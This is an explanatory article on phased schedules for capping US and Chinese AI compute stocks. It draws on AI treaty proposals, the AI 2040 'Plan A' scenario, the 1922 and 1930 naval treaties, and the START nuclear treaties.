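# Phased convergence schedules for AI compute caps: pausing the leader while the trailing power builds up

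## What a phased convergence schedule is and why one is proposed for AI compute

A phased convergence schedule is a timetable in an arms control agreement that brings two unequal rivals to the same limit in stages. The leader, which has more of the limited item, stops adding to its stock or cuts it. The trailing power, which has less, builds toward the same level under a ceiling that rises over time. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 paused battleship building while still allowing some signatories some construction, and the START treaties brought unequal nuclear arsenals under common limits.

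The same approach could govern AI compute, the computing hardware that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems. The two parties would be the United States, which leads, and China. The schedule would limit each country's total processing capacity. No treaty caps that capacity today, and no government or research group appears to have published a complete timetable for capping it, so any figures for such a timetable are illustrative.

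### A two-country example

Suppose country L owns 80 units of compute and country T owns 20. A unit could be, say, 100,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI processor made by the American company Nvidia, and a mix of chips is measured in H100-equivalents by the number of H100s that would match its processing performance. The actual gap between the United States and China is, if anything, wider than four to one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent.

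L and T agree that both will end at 80, and that T will get there over four years.

| | L may hold | T may hold | Ratio of L's limit to T's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Year 1 | 80 | 35 | 2.3 |
| Year 2 | 80 | 50 | 1.6 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 65 | 1.2 |
| Year 4 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 |

The first row shows the baseline, which is the stocks that each side has declared and the other has checked. The rest of the schedule depends on these figures. If T owns 30 units but has declared only 20, it starts with a hidden surplus of 10 units that no later ceiling will remove.

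L's row of 80s is a hold, during which L may replace hardware but may not add to its total. Because the limit is on total performance, not the number of chips, a new processor four times as fast as an H100 counts as four H100-equivalents, and L must retire that much old equipment to install it. L's laboratories can continue their research during the hold, and better algorithms will still let them get more out of the same 80 units.

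T's limits of 35, 50 and 65 are interim ceilings, and 80 is the common level. T has 20 units when the first ceiling of 35 takes effect, so it has 15 units of headroom. The two sides could also choose a common level below L's present stock. If they chose 50, L would face a drawdown of 30 units and T could add 30.

Each phase may start on a set date or after a verified event, such as inspectors confirming that L has added nothing and that T is at or below 35. With a set date, T knows when it may build. Requiring a verified event lets L withhold the next step if the count doesn't confirm compliance, but it also gives T reason to fear that L will find excuses to do so.

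If T turns out to own 42 units in the first year, it has an overshoot of 7. The cause may be an early shipment, a bookkeeping error, or a breakout, which is a deliberate move past the limits to gain an advantage before L can respond. L's response window is the time it has to respond before that advantage becomes decisive.

### Stock caps and training-run caps

Most published proposals for AI treaties instead limit the size of a single training run, the long computation that produces a model. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, while the rest concentrate on verification methods and leave the numbers open.

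Four of the proposals give numbers. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) as a threat to human survival. The other three, also from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some of them also limit processing speed, in FLOP per second, which restricts how much hardware can work together.

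| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for training runs above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, licence above 10¹⁸ |

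An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so Miotti and colleagues' ban on processing speed would start at about 10,000 H100s and Aguirre's at about 100,000. None of these thresholds sets either country's share of the world's chips.

A cap on the size of each run still lets a country with more chips carry out more runs. At 40 percent utilisation, 1,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest run that the strictest of the four proposals permits. If the inspectors approved, a country with a million H100s could carry out a thousand such runs at once, and a country with 250,000 could carry out 250. Both would comply, and the first would still have four times the computing capacity of the second. Similarly, the rule on 16 H100s requires any larger concentration of chips to be in a monitored facility but does not limit how many chips a government may have.

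Two of the eight proposals, those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and of Scher and colleagues, come closer to a stock cap, since Koopmanschap and Barten list both as including caps on chip production. A production cap slows the growth of the total stock of chips, but it does not by itself determine who gets new chips, and it does not affect those already installed.

A cap on training runs makes sense if the danger lies in one very capable model, because it limits the computation that could produce one. National compute totals hardly matter for that purpose, but they do matter when governments also care about their relative strength. Compute that countries are barred from using to train a larger model can still run more copies of a permitted one, and it can be used at full scale if the agreement fails.

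### What a freeze or a bare ceiling leaves unsolved

A treaty could freeze both stocks on the day it takes effect, with no need for a timetable or for negotiation over a common level. But this would make the ratio of 80 to 20 permanent, and T would give up the chance to catch up. A government that expects to narrow the gap without a treaty has little reason to accept that.

An equal ceiling may achieve less than a phased schedule, though it sounds fairer. Suppose both sides accept a limit of 200 units with no timetable, and each doubles its stock every year. The limit restrains neither side until L reaches 200 units, after about sixteen months. T then has 50 units, so the gap between them has grown from 60 units at signature to 150, and T needs two more years to close it.

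Setting the equal ceiling at L's present 80 would fix this, because the limit would bind L at once. T could go from 20 to 80 as fast as it could make or buy chips, which would take two years if its stock doubled annually. The two would still converge, but L would have no warning. Without an interim ceiling, T could lawfully hold any stock up to 80, so L would have no grounds to object if T went from 20 to 75 in a few months and seemed likely to keep going. With an interim ceiling of 35, a count of 50 would exceed the limit, and L would find out while it was still 30 units ahead.

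The leader could also pause alone and hope that its rival follows. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. Their estimate is about model quality, not the number of chips, but it shows why the trailing power also needs a cap. Without one, it could use the pause to catch up without having promised anything in return.

### The terms of AI 2040: Plan A

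The question of parity came up in July 2026 over *AI 2040*, a long scenario subtitled "Plan A" from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The scenario recommends, but does not predict, a deal between the American and Chinese governments that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario's writers individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

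The deal starts with the United States ahead. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, quotes the passage that gives the country a lead in AI capabilities in 2029 and "a significant advantage in compute which will compound the lead". The passage does not quantify the advantage. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a writer who contributed to the scenario, the two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the authors expect them to find 98.5 percent. Each government then moves its chips into licensed data centres that the other side may audit.

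After that, the two governments equalise capability. They set a ceiling on what AI models may be able to do, and both raise it at the same time and rate. The discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement makes clear that compute keeps growing after a temporary shutdown and that much of the restraint falls on new algorithms. Numerical caps on inference, the running of finished models, vary with the privacy of the user and not with the country. According to the critique, they allow 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for consumer services that guarantee they keep no record of what users type, 100 million where that guarantee is only probabilistic, and 100 billion where there is no such guarantee.

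So Plan A has one part of a convergence schedule, an equal limit that rises in steps, but it applies the limit to models. Astral Codex Ten calls the result an "enforced tie" and counts it as a reason for China to sign, since China would otherwise expect to lose. Whether it is a tie also depends on hardware. If two countries have equally capable models but one has four times as many chips, that country can put four times as many copies to work. Plan A addresses a similar problem in economic growth. In the summary's example, if America and China began level and grew at 150 and 100 percent a year, America's economy would be nine times the size of China's after a decade. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Governments could then see the divergence and bargain over it, but the zones do not provide a timetable for ending it.

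In an online discussion of the scenario, a reader argued that China would surely refuse a pause that kept its models a year behind the American ones, and would demand parity or at least the right to build up to it. In that case, the reader said, the United States would have used up its whole lead by the time the pause ended. One of the scenario's authors replied, mostly about secret projects. A covert Chinese programme in the scenario would advance very slowly because it has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, against some 200 million in existence at the start of 2029, roughly half of them devoted to AI research and development. The author also denied that the lead would be gone, arguing that by 2040 better verification would have made everyone confident that no covert project existed. This answers the fear of cheating but not the concern that China could catch up lawfully. The reader raised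 that concern again, arguing that if everybody stopped at today's best model, China would presumably still build its equal.

The reader's objection was about models, but it applies even more strongly to compute. A rival can close a gap in algorithms by reading or stealing ideas, while a gap in hardware lasts until somebody builds more hardware. An author replied with the general point that the party falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the party in front. That is plausible, but it only explains why China might negotiate, not what terms it would accept.

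Relative stocks of compute would matter most if the agreement broke down. According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48 percent. It prepares for this by making new compute easy to destroy. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory. If both sides did so, each would be left with roughly the chips it had before the deal, restoring the original American advantage. Under a convergence schedule, T would instead keep what it had lawfully built, which makes the schedule attractive to T but is a drawback for the leader.

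Some participants in the discussion wanted to act on hardware more directly. One favoured a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute but lets algorithms advance, and guessed that this could provide a delay of 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another asked why the governments would not destroy chip factories and a large part of the existing chips. Both ideas would shrink the world's stock of compute or slow its growth. Neither participant proposed a way to divide the remaining compute between the two countries, which a schedule of national ceilings would provide.

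### Where the US-Chinese talks stand

Official talks have not reached this point. The two governments agreed at their May 2026 summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Euronews published *US and China to seek 'AI dialogue' to communicate shared concerns* (2026) in September, and three days later China's commerce ministry confirmed that a first session had taken place. The session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which also covered tariffs and investment, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

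Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency, listed two commitments from President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States that week: a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. The incident channel could be somewhat useful to a future schedule, since the parties would need a quick way to explain an unexpected count. But the commitments Xinhua listed include no limit on compute, and as of December 2026 the talks have set none.

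## How the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 combined pauses with permitted building

The nearest precedent for this kind of phased limit concerns battleships. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a race to build more battleships. Congress had approved the biggest naval expansion in American history, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, according to a history of the treaties from the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association. Britain would normally have outbuilt both rivals, but the war had left it nearly bankrupt, according to *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing.

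On 12 November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building at once, scrap ships that he named, and keep their fleets in the ratio 5:5:3. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, the fleet levels he proposed were about half those first proposed by the General Board, the US Navy's senior advisory body. The board protested in vain. On 6 February 1922 the three countries, together with France and Italy, signed the Washington Treaty.

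### The ten-year halt

The treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, which in practice were battleships and battlecruisers. It defined them as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns larger than 8 inches. The rules appear in the official British print, HMSO's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924). Apart from a few agreed exceptions, no signatory could begin building a capital ship for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech. After that, a country could replace a ship once it was twenty years old and start building the replacement when the old ship was seventeen. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

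Navies could still use and repair the ships they kept. They could also add up to 3,000 tons to each one for protection against aircraft and submarines, though the three largest navies could make almost no changes to side armour or main guns. If a ship sank by accident, its owner could replace it immediately.

This halt was stricter than the hold in the example of countries L and T, where L may swap old chips for new ones of equal capacity. A navy could manage ten years without replacements because a battleship lasts twenty or more. AI chips become outdated far sooner, so a hold on compute that banned replacement would in effect be a drawdown.

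David Beatty, one of Britain's delegates at the conference, argued for continued building at a slower pace instead of a complete stop. He lost, and Naval Gazing blames the halt for terrible damage to Britain's private battleship industry.

The treaty also limited each country's total replacement tonnage, which was the tonnage its fleet would have once new ships had replaced all the old ones. The fleets of 1922 did not match these limits, so the treaty included tables that would bring them to the permitted tonnage.

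| Country | Tons kept in 1922 | Tons after the agreed exceptions | Limit in tons | Year the tables reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 580,450 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 1941 |
| United States | 500,650 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 1942 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 1942 |
| France | 217,700 | 217,700 | 175,000 | 1936 |
| Italy | 179,900 | 179,900 | 175,000 | 1937 |

The French and Italian figures for 1922 are converted from metric tons to the treaty's ton of 2,240 pounds. Britain and France had to cut the most tonnage. Japan could add about 14,000 tons, less than half the tonnage of a battleship.

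### The replacement tables

Each table lists, year by year, the new ships a country would begin and complete and the old ones it would scrap. From 1931 the American and British building programmes were identical. Each country would begin two ships in 1931, two in 1932, one in 1933 and so on, for a total of fifteen by 1939. The two fleets would converge because Britain would scrap more ships. In 1934, for example, each country would complete two new ships, but Britain would scrap four old ones and the United States three. Japan would begin one ship a year and finish with nine, according to the copy of its table at the online library ibiblio.

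Adding and subtracting the ships one by one gives the tonnage that each country would have had at the end of a given year.

| Year | United States | Britain | Japan | Britain as % of US | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 525,850 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 110 | 57 |
| 1925 | 525,850 | 558,950 | 301,320 | 106 | 57 |
| 1934 | 526,200 | 528,950 | 308,820 | 101 | 59 |
| 1936 | 496,200 | 469,700 | 296,320 | 95 | 60 |
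| 1938 | 506,400 | 497,450 | 305,120 | 98 | 60 |
| 1940 | 515,100 | 521,950 | 312,600 | 101 | 61 |
| 1942 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 100 | 60 |

The path is uneven because ships come in large units. Britain starts 10 percent above the United States, drops 5 percent below it in 1936 and draws level in 1942. The negotiators evidently accepted that each side would be behind for a few years in order to reach parity. Compute comes in smaller units, so a schedule for it could be smoother.

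A scrapping rule tied the disposal of each old ship to the completion of its replacement. When the new ship was complete, the navy had to start disabling the old one, finish within six months, and sink it or break it up within eighteen. If construction ran late, disabling had to begin within four years of the new ship's keel being laid, so a country could not keep an old ship indefinitely by delaying the new one. A leader replacing chips during a hold could also draw out the handover to run old and new data centres side by side, and a similar backstop deadline would prevent this.

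The three largest naval powers never carried out most of this timetable. They met again in London in 1930 and agreed to start no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936 (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). The Washington Treaty expired at the end of 1936 because Japan had given notice two years earlier. While it was in force, the three countries began none of the 39 ships that their tables scheduled from 1931 onwards.

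Britain and the United States converged by scrapping ships instead of building up. Under the London Treaty, Britain gave up five more capital ships, the United States three and Japan one, although each could keep one of them, partly disarmed, for training. That left Britain and the United States with fifteen each and Japan with nine, the numbers that the 1922 tables gave for 1936. The three countries had to dispose of the ships by the middle of 1933, and the US Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1935) records that the American ones had been scrapped or converted by then. At the tonnages listed in 1922, Britain now had about 430,000 tons, the United States 456,000 and Japan 274,000. Britain had gone from 10 percent ahead of the United States in 1922 to 6 percent behind, and the two countries had each added only the two battleships that the 1922 exceptions allowed.

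The naval treaties are mixed evidence for phased schedules. Governments negotiated a detailed twenty-year timetable and carried out the reductions. But no one learned whether rivals would have stuck to a long programme of coordinated building, which a trailing power in compute would care about most.

Fleets with equal numbers of ships also differed in strength. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* counts 160 heavy guns on the fifteen American ships and 118 on the fifteen British ones. Britain's guns were larger on average, so the total weight of shells was only about 10 percent greater for the American ships.

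### The exceptions of 1922

The exceptions to the halt began with the Japanese battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan left each of the three main navies with a single battleship newer than the Battle of Jutland in 1916: *Hood* for Britain, *Maryland* for the United States and *Nagato* for Japan. The plan listed *Mutsu*, *Nagato*'s sister ship, for scrapping as unfinished, but the Japanese delegates replied that she had entered service a few weeks earlier. According to Naval Gazing, donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of her, and scrapping her would have badly hurt public morale.

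Japan kept *Mutsu*, at 33,800 tons, and scrapped an older ship instead. This upset the ratio, so the other two navies received compensation. The United States completed *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both more than 90 percent finished, to preserve the 5:5:3 ratio, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* explained at the time. It had to scrap *Delaware* and *North Dakota* when the new ships were ready, so its total rose by 25,200 tons. Britain had no battleships under construction and won the right to build two of up to 35,000 tons each. It had to scrap four older ships when these were completed, which cut its total by 21,500 tons. The United States and Britain could now have three of the newest ships each and Japan two, where Hughes had allowed each navy one.

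After these changes, Britain still had more tonnage than the United States. *Smaller Navies*, a press report on the compromise, put the surplus at 56,200 tons by American methods of calculation and reported that the negotiators thought it fair because many of the British ships were older. In the final treaty, which let each navy keep its own ratings for completed ships, the surplus was 33,100 tons. Some of the gap thus depended on the method of measurement.

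France and Italy had a different exception: each could lay down new battleships in 1927 and 1929, during everyone else's halt, and again in 1931. The French table at ibiblio begins with 35,000 tons in each of those years and ends with five such blocks complete by 1936, for a total of 175,000 tons, exactly the French limit. According to Naval Gazing, neither country built any battleships during the original ten years. The London Treaty still preserved their right to build the tonnage allotted to 1927 and 1929.

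All these exceptions specified either particular ships or particular years, and the American and British ones listed the ships to be given up in return. A compute agreement would need similar exceptions, because both countries would have nearly finished data centres at signing. A government that had to abandon a site at 90 percent completion could make the argument that Japan made for *Mutsu*. If it won an exemption, the other side would probably want one too.

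### Ships afloat and ships under construction

In 1921, either Britain or the United States could have been called the leader. Britain had the most ships afloat, but the United States had the most under construction and would have overtaken Britain if it had finished them. The treaty's lists show what each of the three main navies gave up.

| Country | Completed ships | Unfinished ships | Ships planned but not begun |
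|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 24 | 0 | 4 |
| United States | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| Japan | 10 | 6 | 8 |

Britain gave up mainly existing ships. Hughes had asked it to give up nineteen older battleships totaling about 411,000 tons, plus four new ships totaling 172,000 tons on which it had spent money but not yet started building, according to The Spectator's *The Washington Conference*. The United States gave up largely ships still under construction. Hughes offered fifteen of these, totaling 618,000 tons, on which his government had already spent $330 million. The *Mutsu* compromise allowed the United States to keep two of them, and the navy converted two more, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, into aircraft carriers.

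If neither country had given up any new ships, the planned vessels and those kept in 1922 would have totalled about 1.1 million tons for the United States and 750,000 for Britain. Britain therefore traded its existing lead for protection against falling behind. The United States got equality sooner and far more cheaply, but gave up a likely lead later on. That lead was not certain, because Congress might not have funded the whole programme. Britain could also barely afford to run the ships it gave up.

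This matters for compute because the United States leads China in installed capacity today. If China were adding compute faster and seemed likely to overtake the United States, an American government would be in roughly Britain's position and might see equality as a good bargain. If the United States also leads in new construction, it has no such reason to accept a common level and would need some other benefit from the agreement, such as lower risk from advanced AI.

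Hughes's bargain also depended on concessions beyond tonnage. Japan's naval planners doubted that a fleet three-fifths the size of America's could win a battle in the western Pacific. They accepted the ratio after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new bases or fortifications on most of their islands there. Without forward bases, an American fleet would arrive weaker. According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, American code-breakers were also reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports about the terms Tokyo would accept.

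### The cruiser timetable of 1930

The Washington Treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. At the London conference in 1930, Japan asked for 70 percent of American strength in cruisers and other smaller warships. According to Naval Gazing (2019), Japanese planners had calculated that a navy needed 70 percent of its enemy's strength to win in its home waters. The United States wanted to keep Japan at 60 percent, and neither country would give way on heavy cruisers, which had guns larger than 6.1 inches.

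Senator David Reed and Ambassador Tsuneo Matsudaira worked out a compromise based on timing. Japan could have twelve heavy cruisers totalling 108,400 tons. It had already built or was building twelve, so the limit was close to a pause in building. The United States could have eighteen, totalling 180,000 tons, but expected to have only fifteen by 1935. It could not lay down the sixteenth before 1933 or complete it before 1936. For the seventeenth the dates were 1934 and 1937, and for the eighteenth 1935 and 1938.

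| Year | Most American heavy cruisers | American tons | Japanese tons | Japan as % of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 15 | 150,000 | 108,400 | 72.3 |
| 1936 | 16 | 160,000 | 108,400 | 67.8 |
| 1937 | 17 | 170,000 | 108,400 | 63.8 |
| 1938 | 18 | 180,000 | 108,400 | 60.2 |

Japan would be above its target in 1935, and the United States would get its preferred ratio three years later. The United States could also replace each of its last three heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which carried smaller guns. If it had replaced all three, Japan's heavy cruiser tonnage would have stayed at 72.3 percent of the American total.

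The treaty expired on 31 December 1936, before the timetable's last two steps, down to 63.8 and 60.2 percent. The parties had promised to meet in 1935 to negotiate a successor, and each was free to take any position there. Japan had therefore accepted a ratio of about 60 percent for a year in which it might no longer be bound. This probably made the terms easier to accept, but it gave the United States no assurance about 1938. A compute schedule that ran past its treaty's expiry date would have the same weakness.

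Japan did better in other categories. It received about 70 percent of the American limit in light cruisers and destroyers, and the same 52,700-ton limit in submarines. Its share of all these smaller warships combined was 69.75 percent. Japan could also begin some replacements early, including up to 19,200 tons of submarines, which gave its shipyards some work during the pause.

Even so, the treaty nearly failed in Tokyo. Admiral Kanji Kato, the naval chief of staff, insisted on a clear 70 percent in cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the terms accepted and, later, to get the treaty approved. An attacker shot Hamaguchi six weeks after the approval, and he eventually died of the wound. The treaty fell short of the admirals' demands by less than a third of a percentage point across all the smaller warships, though by more for heavy cruisers.

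A compute treaty could use the naval timetable's method, but in the opposite direction. Japan, which had the lower limit, paused while the United States built up to a higher one, so the timetable widened the gap between them. A convergence schedule would pause the leader and set the earliest dates for the trailing power's additions. Setting two dates for each ship is also worth copying. The earliest date for laying down a ship was three years before the earliest date for completing it, so a rival could spot a violation long before the ship was ready to fight. A compute treaty could likewise set one date for breaking ground on a data centre and another for switching it on.

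### How slowly the United States used its allowance

During the 1920s the United States built much less than the treaties permitted. The navy wanted large cruisers, which the Washington Treaty allowed in any number. Congress authorised eight but at first paid for only two, and President Calvin Coolidge did not object, according to the U.S. Naval Institute history. One possible reason is that politicians hoped another conference would limit cruisers and save them the money. The United States also built less aircraft carrier tonnage than it was allowed. Its two big conversions, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, accounted for 66,000 of the permitted 135,000 tons.

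American building picked up later. *United States of America 01 January 1935*, an online fleet list, lists fifteen heavy cruisers in service on that date, the number the London Treaty had foreseen. President Franklin Roosevelt put nearly a quarter of a billion dollars into naval construction soon after taking office in 1933. A year later he persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred ships over eight years.

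A ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what a country will actually have. Legislators may refuse to fund construction, or industry may be unable to deliver it. China could fall short in the same way under a compute schedule if it could not make or buy enough chips to reach its cap. The gap with the United States would then stay wider than the schedule implied, and Chinese leaders might conclude that they had agreed to a convergence that was not happening.

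The schedule would also need a rule for unused allowances. Under the London Treaty, a navy that was late in laying down a replacement ship kept the right to build it. This was fair to a country short of money, and it removed the pressure to build before a deadline. But it also let unused rights pile up, so a country could build a great deal at once. If China left 15 units of headroom unused for three years and then used it all in a few months, it would stay under its ceiling, but the United States would get much less warning than the yearly steps were supposed to provide.

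### Which countries converged

Britain and the United States were on course for equal tonnage and came close to it in practice. France and Italy started about 38,000 tons apart, and their tables led to 175,000 tons each. The 1922 tables would have raised Japan's tonnage only from 57 to 60 percent of the American total and kept it there.

Britain and the United States, the two powers that did converge in practice, were an unusual pair because they had just fought a war on the same side and started within about 10 percent of each other. The gap in compute is much larger, with China holding a fifth as much as the United States by the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Even the 5:3 ratio that Japan resented would let China triple its stock relative to the American one. There is no naval precedent for convergence from one-fifth to parity.

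Japan and the United States are the closer political match, since each regarded the other as a likely enemy. Naval Gazing points out that Japan's economy was 18 percent the size of America's, yet it got 60 percent as much tonnage, far more than it could have hoped for in an open race. But Japan's admirals judged the ratio by what they thought they needed for a battle and what it implied about their country's rank. In the 1930s Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies, and it left the system when Britain and the United States refused.

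The unequal ratio gave opponents of arms control in Japan a grievance that lasted for fourteen years, which could be read as support for an equal common level. But Japan had also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and governments had begun to see spending on warships as a way out of the Depression. The historical record cannot show whether parity in 1922 would have kept Japan in the treaty for longer or given a hostile navy more ships.

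### The move to ships outside the limits

Navies competed in cruisers once they could not build battleships. Hughes had wanted to limit every type of warship, but Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and France opposed restrictions on submarines. The conference settled for limiting each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon treated the maximum as the normal size, producing what Time in 1927 called a new type of "super-cruiser". According to the U.S. Naval Institute history, Britain, which had given up the most completed battleships, laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined in the five years after the treaty.

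Extending the limits to smaller ships took eight years. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed, mainly because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. *Peace and Disarmament*, a history of the negotiations, argues that this failure helped the London conference succeed. By then the United States aimed to end naval competition "by limiting all classes of warships", as Navy Secretary Adams said in a U.S. Senate document. The London Treaty set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons and somewhat larger ones that were slow, lightly armed and without torpedoes.

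Under a cap on compute, both governments could still spend more on algorithms, training data and military robots, and chips just below the definition of an AI processor would become more attractive. The cruiser race did not cancel out the battleship limits, because a 10,000-ton cruiser was no substitute for a battleship in a fleet action. Better algorithms are a closer substitute for compute, so the balance in AI capability could shift considerably even if the ratio of national compute stocks stayed exactly the same.

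## How the START treaties brought unequal arsenals to common limits

The naval powers dropped most of their building timetable before it began. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had more success limiting nuclear weapons. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START), they agreed to bring arsenals of different sizes and types under the same limits by set dates. They met the dates in START I, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010. START II, signed in 1993, would have burdened Russia more and never took effect.

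In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) calls START perhaps the closest precedent for an agreement limiting the computing power used to train AI. The comparison fits a cap on national stocks of computing power even better, because START limited how many weapons a country could have.

### What the treaties counted

All three treaties covered strategic weapons, meaning long-range land-based missiles, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. Agreements in the 1970s had limited missile launchers but not warheads, as Woolf (2026) explains in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*. A country could therefore fit more warheads to each missile without exceeding the limits. START I limited both launchers and warheads to prevent this. It counted each missile and its silo, submarine tube or vehicle as one unit, and each bomber as one unit. Here, "launcher"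 means either kind of unit.

Satellite images can't show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the *START I Treaty* assigned each existing type of missile a fixed number, listed in an agreed database. A new type generally counted as carrying the largest number of warheads its owner had flight-tested on it. A deployed silo counted as holding a missile even when it was empty. The treaty also set a limit of 3,600 metric tons on the total weight each side's missiles could carry, because a more powerful missile could be fitted with more warheads later. Measuring compute in H100-equivalents instead of number of chips similarly accounts for how powerful each chip is.

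The rules for counting bombers differed by country. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 such Soviet bombers counted as eight, so the full 150 would count as 1,500 warheads and the full 180 as 1,440. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Whether the two sides were equal depended partly on how their weapons were counted, as it had depended partly on how battleship tonnage was measured in 1922.

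START I also specified when a new weapon began to count toward the limit. A silo counted once builders had finished digging and pouring the concrete, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came first. A country therefore could not keep a reserve of almost-finished silos outside the limit. A compute treaty would need a similar rule for data centres under construction.

### The three phases of START I

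START I allowed seven years for the reductions and set interim ceilings along the way. The same ceilings applied to both countries.

| Deadline after entry into force | Launchers | Warheads | Of which on missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months (December 1997) | 2,100 | 9,150 | 8,050 |
| 60 months (December 1999) | 1,900 | 7,950 | 6,750 |
| 84 months (December 2001) | 1,600 | 6,000 | 4,900 |

The treaty took effect in December 1994, more than three years after its signature. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, and Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan each had to ratify the treaty as its successors. Because the timetable ran from entry into force, the delay moved every deadline back without requiring new negotiations.

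The interim ceilings prevented either country from leaving all its dismantling to the final year. If one fell behind, it would break a limit after three years, when the other still had most of its weapons and could stop dismantling. A leader that agreed to a drawdown of compute would want the same protection. But a large part of the cut in warheads still came late, because the ceiling fell by 1,200 in the second phase and by 1,950 in the third.

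One limit affected only the Soviet Union, because the United States had no heavy land-based missiles. It allowed each country at most 154 of them, with 1,540 warheads. The Soviet missiles were SS-18s, which counted as ten warheads each. In a side letter, the Soviets agreed to eliminate 22 SS-18 launchers a year for seven years, according to *START* (1991), a summary from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group. That came to 154 launchers, half of the original 308. The yearly quota also let the United States check Soviet progress between the three general deadlines.

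A compute schedule could also combine ceilings every year or two with a fixed rate for the items that worry the other side most. But its interim ceilings would have to differ by country. START I could set the same ceiling for both countries at each stage because both started above it. In the example of countries L and T, only L starts as high as the common level.

### The cost of parity under START II

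START II would have limited each country to 3,500 warheads by the start of 2003, after an interim limit of between 3,800 and 4,250. It would also have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead and allowed up to 1,750 warheads on submarine-launched missiles.

START II's ban on land-based missiles with multiple warheads applied to both countries but affected Russia more. Large missiles of this kind were the core of the Russian force, while the United States had most of its warheads on submarines, where multiple warheads remained legal. The Congressional Research Service's *START II Debate in the Russian Duma* (2000) describes the long argument that followed in the lower house of Russia's parliament.

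Money was much of the problem for Russia. Its older missiles and submarines were wearing out, and many members of the Duma expected it to have only about 1,500 warheads by 2010 once the banned missiles were gone. To get closer to the 3,500 allowed, it would have to build new single-warhead land-based missiles. Lev Rokhlin, who chaired the Duma's defence committee, said Russia would need 500 to 700 of them. He put the cost of the missiles, silos and supporting infrastructure at $40 billion to $50 billion, or very roughly $60 million to $100 million per missile.

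Rokhlin opposed the treaty, and his estimate does not fit well with the forecast of 1,500 warheads. Adding 700 would bring the total to only 2,200, so he must have expected more of the existing force to survive. But the treaty's supporters agreed that Russia could not afford to build up to the limit.

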